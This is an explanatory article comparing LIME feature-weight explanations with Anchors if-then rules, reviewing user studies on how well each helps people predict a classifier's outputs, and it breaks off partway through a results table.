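# Do If-Then Rules or Feature Weights Better Help People Predict a Model's Behavior? The User Studies

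## Two ways to explain a prediction, and how to test whether they help

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It may label a loan applicant as likely to repay or likely to default, or a film review as positive or negative. A learning algorithm usually sets the classifier's criteria by fitting it to past examples, and the result may combine hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical parameters. Even someone who read all of them could not tell why the classifier labeled a particular applicant as likely to default. Researchers call such a program a black-box model because they can observe its outputs, but its inner workings are hidden or too complex to understand.

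Software can explain a single prediction of a black-box model. Such an explanation is called local, and it is valid only for inputs similar to the one explained. One common form is the feature-weight explanation, a list of input features with signed numbers that show how far each pushed the prediction up or down. The best-known method for producing these lists is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Anchors* (2018), the same researchers proposed explaining a prediction with an if-then rule, which they called an anchor. When the rule's conditions hold, the model almost always gives the same prediction. They argued that people predict a model's behavior better from rules than from weights, and their small user study supported this. Some later experiments found the reverse.

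### A list of weights

A complex model may behave simply near one input even when no short description fits the whole model, and LIME relies on this. The software makes altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. If f is the model, g the linear formula and π(z) the closeness of a copy z to the original, LIME chooses the g that minimizes the sum of π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² over all the copies, with a cap on how many features g may use. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge.

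For data in tables the output looks a little different. Imagine a lender whose model takes five facts about an applicant and returns a probability of repayment, with anything above 0.5 counting as the prediction "repays". The model gives 0.81 to an applicant aged 44 who earns $62,000, owes $9,000, has held the same job for eight years and has never defaulted. LIME might return this (all the numbers are invented):

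| Part of the explanation | Weight |
|---|---|
| Intercept (starting value) | 0.30 |
| No past default | +0.25 |
| Income between $48,000 and $70,000 | +0.15 |
| Debt between $5,000 and $12,000 | +0.10 |
| More than six years in the job | +0.08 |
| Age between 38 and 51 | −0.06 |
| Sum | 0.82 |

The sum is close to the model's output of 0.81 but doesn't equal it, because the formula is an approximation. Participants in experiments see much the same information. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) showed participants five features with their weights, the intercept, the sum and the model's output.

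The +0.15 in this table applies to the income range as a whole and doesn't measure the effect of each extra dollar. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the software by default cuts each numerical feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. A feature then counts as 1 if a case falls in the same range as the explained case, and as 0 otherwise. According to the LIME package's documentation, a category such as "past default" likewise counts as 1 if its value is the same as in the explained case. *bLIMEy* (2019), a paper on explainers of this type, describes the weights as measuring the effect of leaving the ranges that contain the explained case.

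Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula that makes this exact in one limiting case, where all copies count equally regardless of distance. A feature's weight then equals the model's average output for copies inside the range minus its average output for copies outside it. "Outside" includes values both below and above the range, so an applicant who earns $90,000 loses the 0.15 just as one who earns $20,000 does, although most readers would expect a higher income to help.

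### A rule

For the same applicant, an anchor might be "if the applicant has no past default and earns more than $48,000, the model predicts 'repays'." Debt, age and years in the job do not appear because changing them almost never changes the prediction as long as both conditions hold.

Two numbers describe such a rule. Rule precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the prediction that the rule states. Write x for the explained input and z for an input drawn at random from those that satisfy the rule. Then

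precision = E[1(f(x) = f(z))],

where the bracketed term is 1 when the model gives z the same prediction as x and 0 when it does not, and E is the average over all such z. Ribeiro and colleagues call a rule an anchor only if this average reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.95. Rule coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. Suppose the lender's rule has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.40. Of 1,000 applicants, 400 then meet both conditions, and the model predicts "repays" for 388 of those 400.

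The "inputs" in these definitions are artificial. For tables, the software holds the rule's conditions fixed and samples the rest of the row from existing data. For text, it swaps the remaining words for similar words of the same part of speech. It also estimates precision from a finite sample, so in the 2018 paper a rule clears the threshold with 95% probability. The precision estimate is less reliable for applicants unlike those in the lender's files.

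In *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier workshop paper on the same idea, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that a rule can be perfectly precise but useless if its conditions are so specific that only the explained case meets them, so they also want coverage. Precision and coverage trade off, because adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the set of inputs it applies to.

The tension is severe for inputs near the model's decision boundary, where small changes flip the prediction. In an example from the 2018 paper, a model uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave one man a 57% chance, and his anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, marital status, age range and occupation. The rule is correct but describes hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a LIME explanation may be better in such a case, because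 it gives some idea of what mattered.

### Applying each to a new case

Suppose a new applicant is 33, earns $55,000, owes $20,000, has been in their current job for two years and has never defaulted. What will the model predict?

Someone given the weights must first judge whether this applicant is similar enough to the 44-year-old for the list to be useful. If so, the person drops every weight whose range no longer fits, which removes debt, job and age and leaves 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70. That is above 0.5, so the answer is "repays". The arithmetic is tedious but well defined. Judging similarity is harder, because the new applicant differs on three of the five features and the list doesn't indicate whether three is too many.

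The person with the rule checks its two conditions. Both hold, so the person predicts "repays", and the rule's precision indicates roughly how often such a prediction will be right.

If the original applicant had a past default and nothing else changed, the weights would give 0.82 − 0.25 = 0.57. That still means "repays", but a modest error in the approximation would reverse it. The rule would no longer apply, so someone using it should answer "I don't know". Concluding that the model predicts "defaults" would be a mistake, because an anchor gives a sufficient condition for a prediction and no information about inputs that don't meet it. People make this kind of mistake with both rules and weights, and these mistakes matter a good deal to the experiments' results.

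### The argument about unclear coverage

The case for anchors rests largely on that missing first step, judging similarity. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate it with a neural network that classifies the sentiment of short sentences. The network rates "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME's explanation of that prediction gives the word "not" a positive weight. The weight is accurate for this sentence, but a reader who applies it to a sentence containing "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to push that sentence toward positive too. The anchors for the two sentences prevent this mistake. One is that if "not" and "bad" both occur, the model predicts positive, and the other is that if "not" and "good" both occur, it predicts negative. When one of the words is missing, the reader knows that the rule does not apply.

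Ribeiro and colleagues claim that weight lists generally have unclear coverage, meaning that readers cannot see where a list stops being valid. Readers therefore use it where it fails and have low human precision, which is the share of a person's predictions about the model that are right, excluding "I don't know" answers. They add that even where a model is nearly linear around an input, people may misjudge which other inputs count as close.

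*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats any local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple classifier meant to imitate the model inside that region. An anchor on numerical data gives the reader both parts. The region is a box, with an interval for each feature, and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in it. LIME gives the reader a linear formula but leaves the region implicit.

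In the default version for tables, the fitted formula probably has no region of validity in any ordinary sense. Garreau and von Luxburg give the closeness of a copy as exp(−k/1.5d), where d is the number of features and k is the number that fall outside the explained case's ranges. A copy that differs on every feature still enters the fit with a weight of about 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy that differs on none. Because the software picks among the four ranges at random, a typical copy lies outside the original range on three features in four. The fitted formula is therefore a compromise across much of the data, weighted moderately toward the explained case.

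How much harm the missing boundary does depends on the model. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's coefficients. If each feature acts more or less independently of the others, a weight learned from one case should therefore carry over tolerably well to distant ones, and the missing boundary does little harm. The sentiment example is the opposite extreme, since the effect of "not" depends entirely on the word after it. The example also mixes two weaknesses, because the list of weights has no stated limits and a sum of single-word weights cannot express a combination of words. Anchors handle the combination because a rule can join conditions with "and". The example fairly shows that weights can mislead, but it is weak evidence about how often they do so on, say, loan data.

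Feature weights can also be given a boundary. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, attach an anchor-style box to a LIME-style formula. They require the formula and the model to agree within a chosen tolerance inside the box, for example over 99% of its volume with 99% confidence. They also prove that the number of model queries needed to find the largest such box can grow exponentially with the number of features, so their algorithm looks for a large box that may not be the largest. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) describes another way to certify such a region with a limited number of queries. Printing the boundary with the list of weights would answer much of the 2018 objection, but it would give the user more to read.

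### Testing whether people can predict the model

Researchers usually study whether unclear coverage misleads people in practice by measuring simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. The term had a stricter meaning in Lipton's (2016) *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, where it described models simple enough that a person could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. No black-box model meets that definition. The looser sense requires only that the person predict the outputs correctly, by any method.

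Two tests of simulatability go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which described both without using the term. In its version of forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Hase and Bansal noticed that a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability for the input, so the person can read the answer from the explanation. In their experiment, people therefore studied one set of predictions with explanations and then predicted the model's output on different inputs. This version of forward simulation tests what people carry over to new cases.

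Counterfactual simulation has changed more. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed showing people an input, its output and an explanation, and asking what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal instead edited the input themselves and asked people to predict the model's output for the edited version. This scales better because researchers don't have to collect and score participants' own edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to compare explanations of language models.

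In one item from Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test, the rule and the feature weights failed in different ways. The model had rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model rated it negative. The rule did not apply to the edited review, so participants who had it could only guess. For the original review, LIME listed five words with weights smaller than 0.04 in absolute value, and a baseline of 0.91. Anyone who added the weights to the baseline would have wrongly predicted that the rating stayed positive.

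### Predicting, deciding and trusting

People who can predict a model's output can't necessarily use the model well. A loan officer may know exactly what the lender's model will output for an applicant and have no idea whether the applicant will repay. Ribeiro and colleagues, in the LIME paper, also distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and a person can have either kind of trust without being able to predict the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim class simulation tests as simplified tasks, which are easier to run than trials in a real application but give less direct evidence of benefit there.

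Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found that people's accuracy at predicting an AI, their trust in it and the accuracy of their decisions with its help do not always go together. Their participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and most said they trusted the AI more when it showed similar meals. In a second experiment, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and most of those who saw explanations trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients. Yet when the advice was wrong, they reached the right answer in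 only 48% of cases with ingredient lists, against 63% with similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference between the experiments, because predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. The experiments test how far a prediction score can stand in for other benefits, not whether anchors are better than LIME lists, since they used neither.

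*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports similar results from a larger set of experiments, in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its outputs. People who saw a formula with two features predicted the model's outputs best, but they did not follow its advice more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, when the model badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the mistake.

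## Earlier experiments: people working through whole rule sets and linear formulas

In some experiments on rules and weights, researchers showed people an entire model, simple enough to fit on a screen, and asked them to work out its output. Because the explanation was the model itself rather than a description of a black box, it covered every input and was always right about the output, so any mistake was the reader's. These experiments therefore measure how quickly and accurately people can use rules and weights.

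### Tables, trees and rules with sums in them

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, came closest to comparing plain conditions with arithmetic. They gave inexperienced users credit-scoring models in four formats: decision tables, which are grids listing combinations of conditions and the outcome of each; decision trees, which are branching series of questions; ordinary if-then rules; and "oblique" rules, whose conditions contain weighted sums. An ordinary rule might require an income above $48,000 and a debt below $20,000. An oblique rule might require that twice the income minus three times the debt exceed $60,000, so the reader has to calculate before knowing whether the rule applies.

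Huysmans and colleagues asked participants questions about the models and recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Tables did best on all three, and participants also preferred them. Larger models lowered accuracy and confidence in every format, according to the summary in Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*.

Tables also beat ordinary rules, and neither involves arithmetic, so the layout of the same kind of condition evidently matters a good deal. The advantage of tables over formulas therefore doesn't isolate the effect of arithmetic.

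### Rules that stand alone and rules that depend on each other

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, compared two ways of connecting rules. In a rule set, each rule applies on its own, and the order doesn't matter. In an ordered list, "else" joins the rules, so a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does.

One of their lists, learned from medical records, shows the difficulty. It first assigns lung cancer to smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, then depression to anyone at risk of depression, then diabetes to people aged 60 or over whose body mass index exceeds a cutoff. To apply the diabetes rule correctly, a reader must check its two conditions and also check that no earlier rule applies. For example, a 65-year-old who meets both conditions but is at risk of depression gets the label "depression".

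Forty-seven students in a data mining course at Stanford, all familiar with if-then logic, took part. Each saw either a rule set or an ordered list for diagnosing diseases. They answered ten true-or-false questions about whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. In two further questions, they described in writing everyone to whom the model would assign a given disease.

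| | Rule set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions judged correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The students who had the list often forgot that a rule applies only when none of the earlier rules do. Some described one disease by the absence of another, writing for example that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis probably has depression. Students in both groups sometimes gave only one rule for a disease when the model had several.

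The gap in written descriptions is probably too large to be due to chance, but the times for the list are based on little data. If half the students saw the list, they wrote only about eight correct descriptions in total. The two models also came from different algorithms. The set had 12 rules and covered all the diseases, while the list had 11 and left out two rare blood cancers. So the "else" is only one of the differences that could explain the results.

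The printed length of the rules can't explain why people did worse with the list. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average of 3.2 conditions per rule for the set and 8.5 for the list, but the list's figure includes the conditions of all preceding rules. If the list's 11 rules were about equally long, each had only one or two conditions of its own, fewer than the average rule in the set.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

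Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, avoided the problem of mismatched models by writing their rule sets by hand and changing one or two properties at a time. The rules were about imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge would not affect people's answers. One version linked an alien's circumstances, such as its mood and the weather, to the foods it wanted, and the other linked symptoms to medicines. An on-screen dictionary defined each category of food or medicine.

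They recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and kept 367. Most of those dropped had failed the practice questions. Participants answered three types of question. They chose a food or medicine that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one fitted, or judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change that result.

The cost in time depended heavily on what made the rules complex:

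| Change to the rules | Extra time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in a rule's output | About 2 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1 to 2 seconds, not statistically significant |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm". The rule set can define it once under a name or spell it out wherever it occurs. People took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the food version and 13 seconds longer in the medicine version, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, as they would in a computer program. They suggest that names may have slowed people down by making the rules harder to scan for the relevant facts, but they didn't test this.

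None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. This is weak evidence that the changes don't matter, because everyone in the analysis had already shown in practice that they could do the task. The instructions also put accuracy ahead of speed, so people who found a rule set difficult had reason to slow down rather than guess.

The type of question mattered more. Questions about a changed fact took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than choosing a food or medicine, and people got more of them wrong. These questions resemble counterfactual simulation and are hard partly because the reader has to evaluate two cases. People made these errors even though the rules were complete and exact, so a low score on a counterfactual test of a local explanation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was poor.

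The results are fairly encouraging for anchors. An anchor is a single rule, usually short, and on tabular data it uses features the reader can already see, so it introduces no new concepts. Lage and colleagues didn't vary the length of the "if" part, because people could quickly scan it for the relevant facts. The outputs took more reading, but an anchor's output is only one predicted label.

### Two visible weights and eight visible weights

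Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested linear formulas in experiments on apartment prices. In the first experiment, the 998 people who were given a model studied ten apartments with the model's prices, then guessed its prices for twelve new ones. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden, which made four groups. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

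The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this formula gives $1,015,000, which the screen rounded to $1.0 million. People who could see it predicted the model's prices best. The least accurate were those who could see the eight-feature formula, who did worse than even people who saw no formula and had only the ten examples. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but they got the same result when they recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten.

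This result is striking because the eight-feature formula was exactly true and its extra terms hardly mattered. The researchers had given bathrooms, square feet and the constant the same numbers in both formulas, and had picked apartments for which the two rounded prices agreed. Anyone who ignored the other six terms would have got every typical apartment right. Participants could not have known this, and they did worse with the eight weights than with no weights at all. Some of the trouble may have come from the particular weights rather than their number. For instance, the formula lowered the price for each additional room, which makes sense statistically but looks like a mistake.

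Besides saving effort, a short formula with visible weights made it easier to predict the model's price when that price was unreasonable. The model put a very high price on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms. People who couldn't see the formula guessed too low, apparently because they assumed the model would also treat the apartment as odd.

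People may also remember a simple formula. In a pilot for a later experiment, participants estimated the price of each new apartment before seeing the model's answer. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's, although nobody had asked them to imitate it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that they had learned the weights. If so, people can remember a short list of weights and apply it to new cases, as they must when using LIME.

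These experiments don't establish how many weights are too many. LIME lists often contain about five weights, which is between the two sizes tested here. In a study by Liedeker and colleagues, 280 people rated explanations of a credit model. They found the ones that named LIME's top features more understandable as the number of features rose from one to three. But those explanations left out the numerical weights, and the participants only rated them, so nobody had to calculate anything.

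### The evidence that rules are easier

Ribeiro and colleagues state in *Anchors* that users prefer rules to the alternatives, and trust and understand them better. They cite *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), and a 2007 study by Stumpf and colleagues in support.

Lim and colleagues showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behavior along with different types of explanation, then tested how well they understood the system. People understood it better when told why the system had done something than when told why it had not done something else. The "why" explanations named the conditions that had led to an output, so they somewhat resembled anchors. The study supports telling people which conditions produced an output, but it can't show that they would have learned less from a list of feature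 weights, because no group received one.

The same passage cites Lakkaraju and colleagues for the claim that short, separate rules are easier to interpret than decision lists or trees. Their user study included lists but no trees. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that linear explanations are harder to apply than rules because they require mental calculation, but they cite no experiment for this. Lage and colleagues mention a 2004 study by Hayete and Bienkowska that gives some indirect support. It found a preference for decision trees that test one feature at a time over trees that use weighted sums. But a preference doesn't show that people predict more accurately, and the apartment experiments, where people did calculate badly, had no group with rules.

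### From whole models to local explanations

The argument about calculation is still plausible for tabular data. LIME's format weakens it in one way, because a LIME list for a table requires only checking ranges and adding, while the apartment formula required multiplication. But the format also strengthens it, because someone with five weights makes five checks before adding, while someone with a two-condition anchor makes only two checks. The anchor should therefore take less effort, unless it is one of the long rules that arise near a decision boundary.

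Besides the effort of working through it, a local explanation requires people to decide whether it applies to the case at hand. Nobody had to decide this in any of these experiments, because the model on the screen applied to every case. Ribeiro and colleagues expect feature weights to fail at this step, and experiments with complete formulas can't reveal such a failure. The good results with the two-feature formula may therefore overstate how well people would do with weights that hold only near one apartment.

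Rules, too, lose something when they become local, because an anchor has no default label for the inputs it doesn't match. The rule sets in the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues had such a default, as well as a way to settle conflicts between rules, and one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases in their datasets. A few anchors from different predictions resemble a rule set because each can be read independently, but they may leave most inputs uncovered.

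Someone who applied the apartment formula without mistakes would match the model every time, but someone who applies an anchor or a LIME list just as carefully will sometimes be wrong. A wrong prediction can therefore result from the reader's mistake or from the explanation's limits, and a test score alone doesn't show which. Finding out whether the effort saved by a rule makes up for the cases it leaves unanswered requires a direct comparison, such as the one in *Anchors*, where Ribeiro and colleagues timed people using both kinds of explanation.

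## The 2018 Anchors study: rules gave fewer answers and fewer mistakes

Before testing people, Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors and LIME lists on simulated users. A simulated user is a program that takes the explanation of one prediction and, for each new case, either predicts the model's output or abstains. It makes no errors in reading conditions or calculating sums, so its mistakes come only from the explanation and the policy for applying it.

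### Simulated users

The obvious policy for an anchor is for the program to predict when all the rule's conditions hold and abstain otherwise. A LIME list has no such limit, so the researchers had to invent a policy, and they tried several.

In *Nothing Else Matters*, the 2016 workshop paper, Ribeiro and colleagues let the program apply a LIME list to any case within a fixed distance of the explained one. They trained a model made of 400 decision trees on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and another on hospital records to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days, later or never. Relaxing the distance limit let the program answer more cases with LIME, and lowering the precision required of an anchor let it answer more with anchors. When it answered the same share of cases with either method, it was right more often with anchors. It did especially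 badly with LIME on the hospital records, which have more features. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed this to the distance measure, which works less well as the number of features grows.

The researchers conceded that these datasets suited rules. Both models behaved simply over most of their inputs, and two well-chosen anchors covered 65% of the census cases and 81% of the hospital cases. The researchers expected people using anchors to perform much as the program had, but wrote that only an experiment with people could show how they would perform with LIME.

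The simulations in *Anchors* used the census data again and added two datasets. In one, the models predicted which released prisoners would be rearrested, and in the other, which loans from the website Lending Club would turn out bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained three models on each dataset: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability; 400 boosted decision trees; and a small neural network. They then simulated two ways of using LIME. A "naive" user applied each list of weights to every test case, no matter how much it differed from the case the list explained. A more careful user answered only when the LIME formula gave a probability above some cutoff.

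| Data and model | Precision, anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income, trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income, neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest, trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
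| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans, trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors' precision was close to or above the required 95% in every row. The naive LIME user was right between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time, and did no better than that even for logistic regression, where a list of weights should carry over best to distant cases. One likely reason is that a LIME list leaves out some features and treats each numerical range as a yes-or-no fact, so it loses information about any model. On each dataset the naive user did worst with the neural network, but the drop was large only on the rearrest data, which suggests that combinations of features mattered more there.

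The precision figures compare a program that always makes a prediction with one that rarely does. In the rearrest data, the average anchor for the neural network applied to 1.1% of the test cases. Given 1,000 former prisoners, the anchor user would make predictions about 11 and get about ten right. The naive LIME user would make predictions about all 1,000, with 657 right and 343 wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues made the comparison fairer by setting the cutoff separately for each model and dataset so that the LIME user's average precision matched the anchor user's. They then compared how many cases each user answered. LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and anchors in four. LIME covered about twice as many income cases, while anchors covered two to three times as many loan cases. The loan anchors probably covered so many cases because a single feature often determined the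 prediction. For example, a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less was enough for the model to predict a bad loan.

To find the right cutoffs, the researchers had to look at the model's outputs on the test cases, which no real user could do. The cutoffs ranged from 67% to 91% and often differed widely between models trained on the same data. In the earlier lending example, the weights that still applied to the new applicant added up to 0.70, so a reader would predict "repays" with a cutoff of 67% but abstain with a cutoff of 91%.

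Ribeiro and colleagues again tried limiting LIME by distance, and it did strictly worse than limiting it by probability. This complicates their argument about unclear coverage, which assumes that a reader must judge how similar a new case is to the explained one. For these models, a reader would have done better to check whether the sum was far from 0.5.

They also gave the simulated users several explanations at a time. With randomly chosen explanations, neither form clearly covered more cases at the same precision. Anchors did better when an algorithm picked explanations that together applied to as many cases as possible. For the trees trained on the rearrest data, coverage rose from 4.8% on average with one random anchor to around 50% with ten chosen ones. Much of an anchor's usefulness therefore depends on which predictions the software explains. This matters for the experiment with people,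 who saw at most two explanations per dataset.

### Twenty-six students and four tasks

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who already knew what a model and a prediction were. Each student worked with the income data, the rearrest data and then two photographs.

The paper includes examples of anchors for these datasets. In one, the model predicts an income of $50,000 or less if a person has never married and has no capital gains or losses. In another, the model predicts no rearrest if a person has no earlier convictions or prison violations and their crime was not against property.

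For the photographs, the model was a visual question-answering system, which takes a picture and a question about it and returns an answer. The explanations covered only the wording of the question. Anchors can be very short and odd. In one example from the paper, a similar system answered "dog" when asked what animal a picture featured, and the anchor was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" when asked what floor the picture featured. A person who knew the rule would predict that answer correctly, unlike someone who assumed that the system understood the question. The system in the experiment could give 1,000 different answers, so Ribeiro and colleagues restricted it to the five most common to keep the task manageable.

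On the income and rearrest data, each student went through three rounds:

1. They looked at ten of the model's predictions without explanations, then predicted its output for ten random test cases.
2. They saw one explanation and predicted ten cases.
3. They saw two explanations and predicted ten cases.

Each student had LIME lists for one dataset and anchors for the other. With the photographs, each student again had LIME for one picture and anchors for the other, and predicted the model's answers to 20 questions before seeing an explanation and 20 afterward. The explanations were similar in size, with at most five terms in a LIME list and one to five conditions in an anchor.

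The instructions told students to predict only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The researchers measured human precision and perceived coverage, the share of test cases on which a student made a prediction. The instructions suited anchors better than LIME, because students can always add up LIME's weights, but the weights never clearly show when to choose "I don't know".

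### Precision, coverage and time

These are the results for all four tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues don't define the ± values, which presumably measure variation among the students.

| Task and explanation | Human precision | Perceived coverage | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 ± 14 |
| Income, one LIME list | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 ± 10 |
| Income, one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 ± 4 |
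| Income, two LIME lists | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 ± 20 |
| Income, two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 ± 3 |
| Rearrest, none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 ± 26 |
| Rearrest, one LIME list | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 ± 6 |
| Rearrest, one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 ± 5 |
| Rearrest, two LIME lists | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 ± 7 |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 ± 10 |
| First photograph, none | 61.5% | 39.8% | 18.7 ± 20 |
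| First photograph, LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 8.6 ± 3 |
| First photograph, anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 5.4 ± 2 |
| Second photograph, none | 68.4% | 30.8% | 13.9 ± 20 |
| Second photograph, LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 11.1 ± 8 |
| Second photograph, anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 3.7 ± 1 |

Anchors gave higher precision than LIME in four of the six comparisons, usually by a wide margin. In the other two, LIME was ahead by 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points, differences too small to be meaningful in a study of this size. Precision also varied less with anchors (87.4% to 100%) than with LIME (57.5% to 98.1%). On the first photograph, students with LIME were slightly less precise than students with no explanation, but they answered almost twice as many questions. Seeing the weights evidently made them more willing to answer without making them more accurate, an overconfidence that Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted.

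Students with anchors answered fewer cases than students with LIME in every comparison, partly because a single anchor supports only one prediction. If the model gives each label about half the time, a nearly perfect rule can't cover much more than half the cases, so the 43.1% coverage with one income anchor is fairly close to the most one rule could allow. A LIME list doesn't have this limit, because the sum can fall on either side of 0.5. A second anchor can supply a rule for the other label or another group of cases, and perceived coverage rose with two anchors, to 62.3% for income and 45.4% for rearrest.

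These figures are much higher than in the simulations, where the average anchor covered 7.6% to 10.7% of the income cases and 1.1% to 6.8% of the rearrest cases. One possible reason is that the researchers picked anchors with unusually wide coverage for the experiment, but they don't report how they picked them. Another is that students sometimes answered when the rule didn't apply, relying on the examples they had seen or on common sense. Ribeiro and colleagues write that the students knew to choose "I don't know" when the explanation did not cover a case. The high precision supports their claim, but checking it directly would require the number of test cases each rule covered, which they don't report.

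Students were faster with anchors in all six comparisons. With two explanations of the income model, they took 10.5 seconds per prediction with anchors and 37.8 seconds with LIME. Some of this advantage might come from abstaining, since students can quickly see that a rule doesn't apply and choose "I don't know". If the reported times are averages over all test cases, including those where students abstained, dividing them by the share of cases answered correctly gives the time per correct answer. For one explanation of the income model, this is about 47 seconds with LIME and 30 with an anchor. Anchors remain faster on this measure in every comparison except the rearrest data with one explanation, where students needed about 60 seconds per correct answer with an anchor and 45 with LIME.

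In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with anchors. Many students commented that applying anchors was easier than combining LIME's weights, especially when they had more than one explanation. These comments support the argument about mental arithmetic, which had little direct evidence before.

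The answers to the two poll questions also differ slightly. Five students did not prefer anchors, but only two expected to be more precise with LIME. So at least three students did not prefer anchors even though they thought anchors would make them more precise. They may have cared about how many cases they could answer, but the researchers don't report asking about that.

### Counting the questions people skipped

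Human precision is measured only on the cases that students answered. Multiplying it by perceived coverage, the share of cases they answered, gives the share of all test cases they got right. With one LIME list for the income model, for example, students answered 89.2% of the cases and were right on 68.3% of those. They therefore got about 61% of all cases right (0.892 × 0.683), got 28% wrong and left 11% unanswered.

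Ribeiro and colleagues don't make this calculation, and its results are approximate because it multiplies averages. The published precision figures appear to be averages of individual students' scores. If students who answered more cases were also less accurate, the true share of wrong answers would be somewhat higher than the calculated share.

| Comparison | LIME: right | LIME: wrong | Anchors: right | Anchors: wrong | Penalty at which anchors overtake LIME |
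|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 61% | 28% | 43% | 0% | 0.6 |
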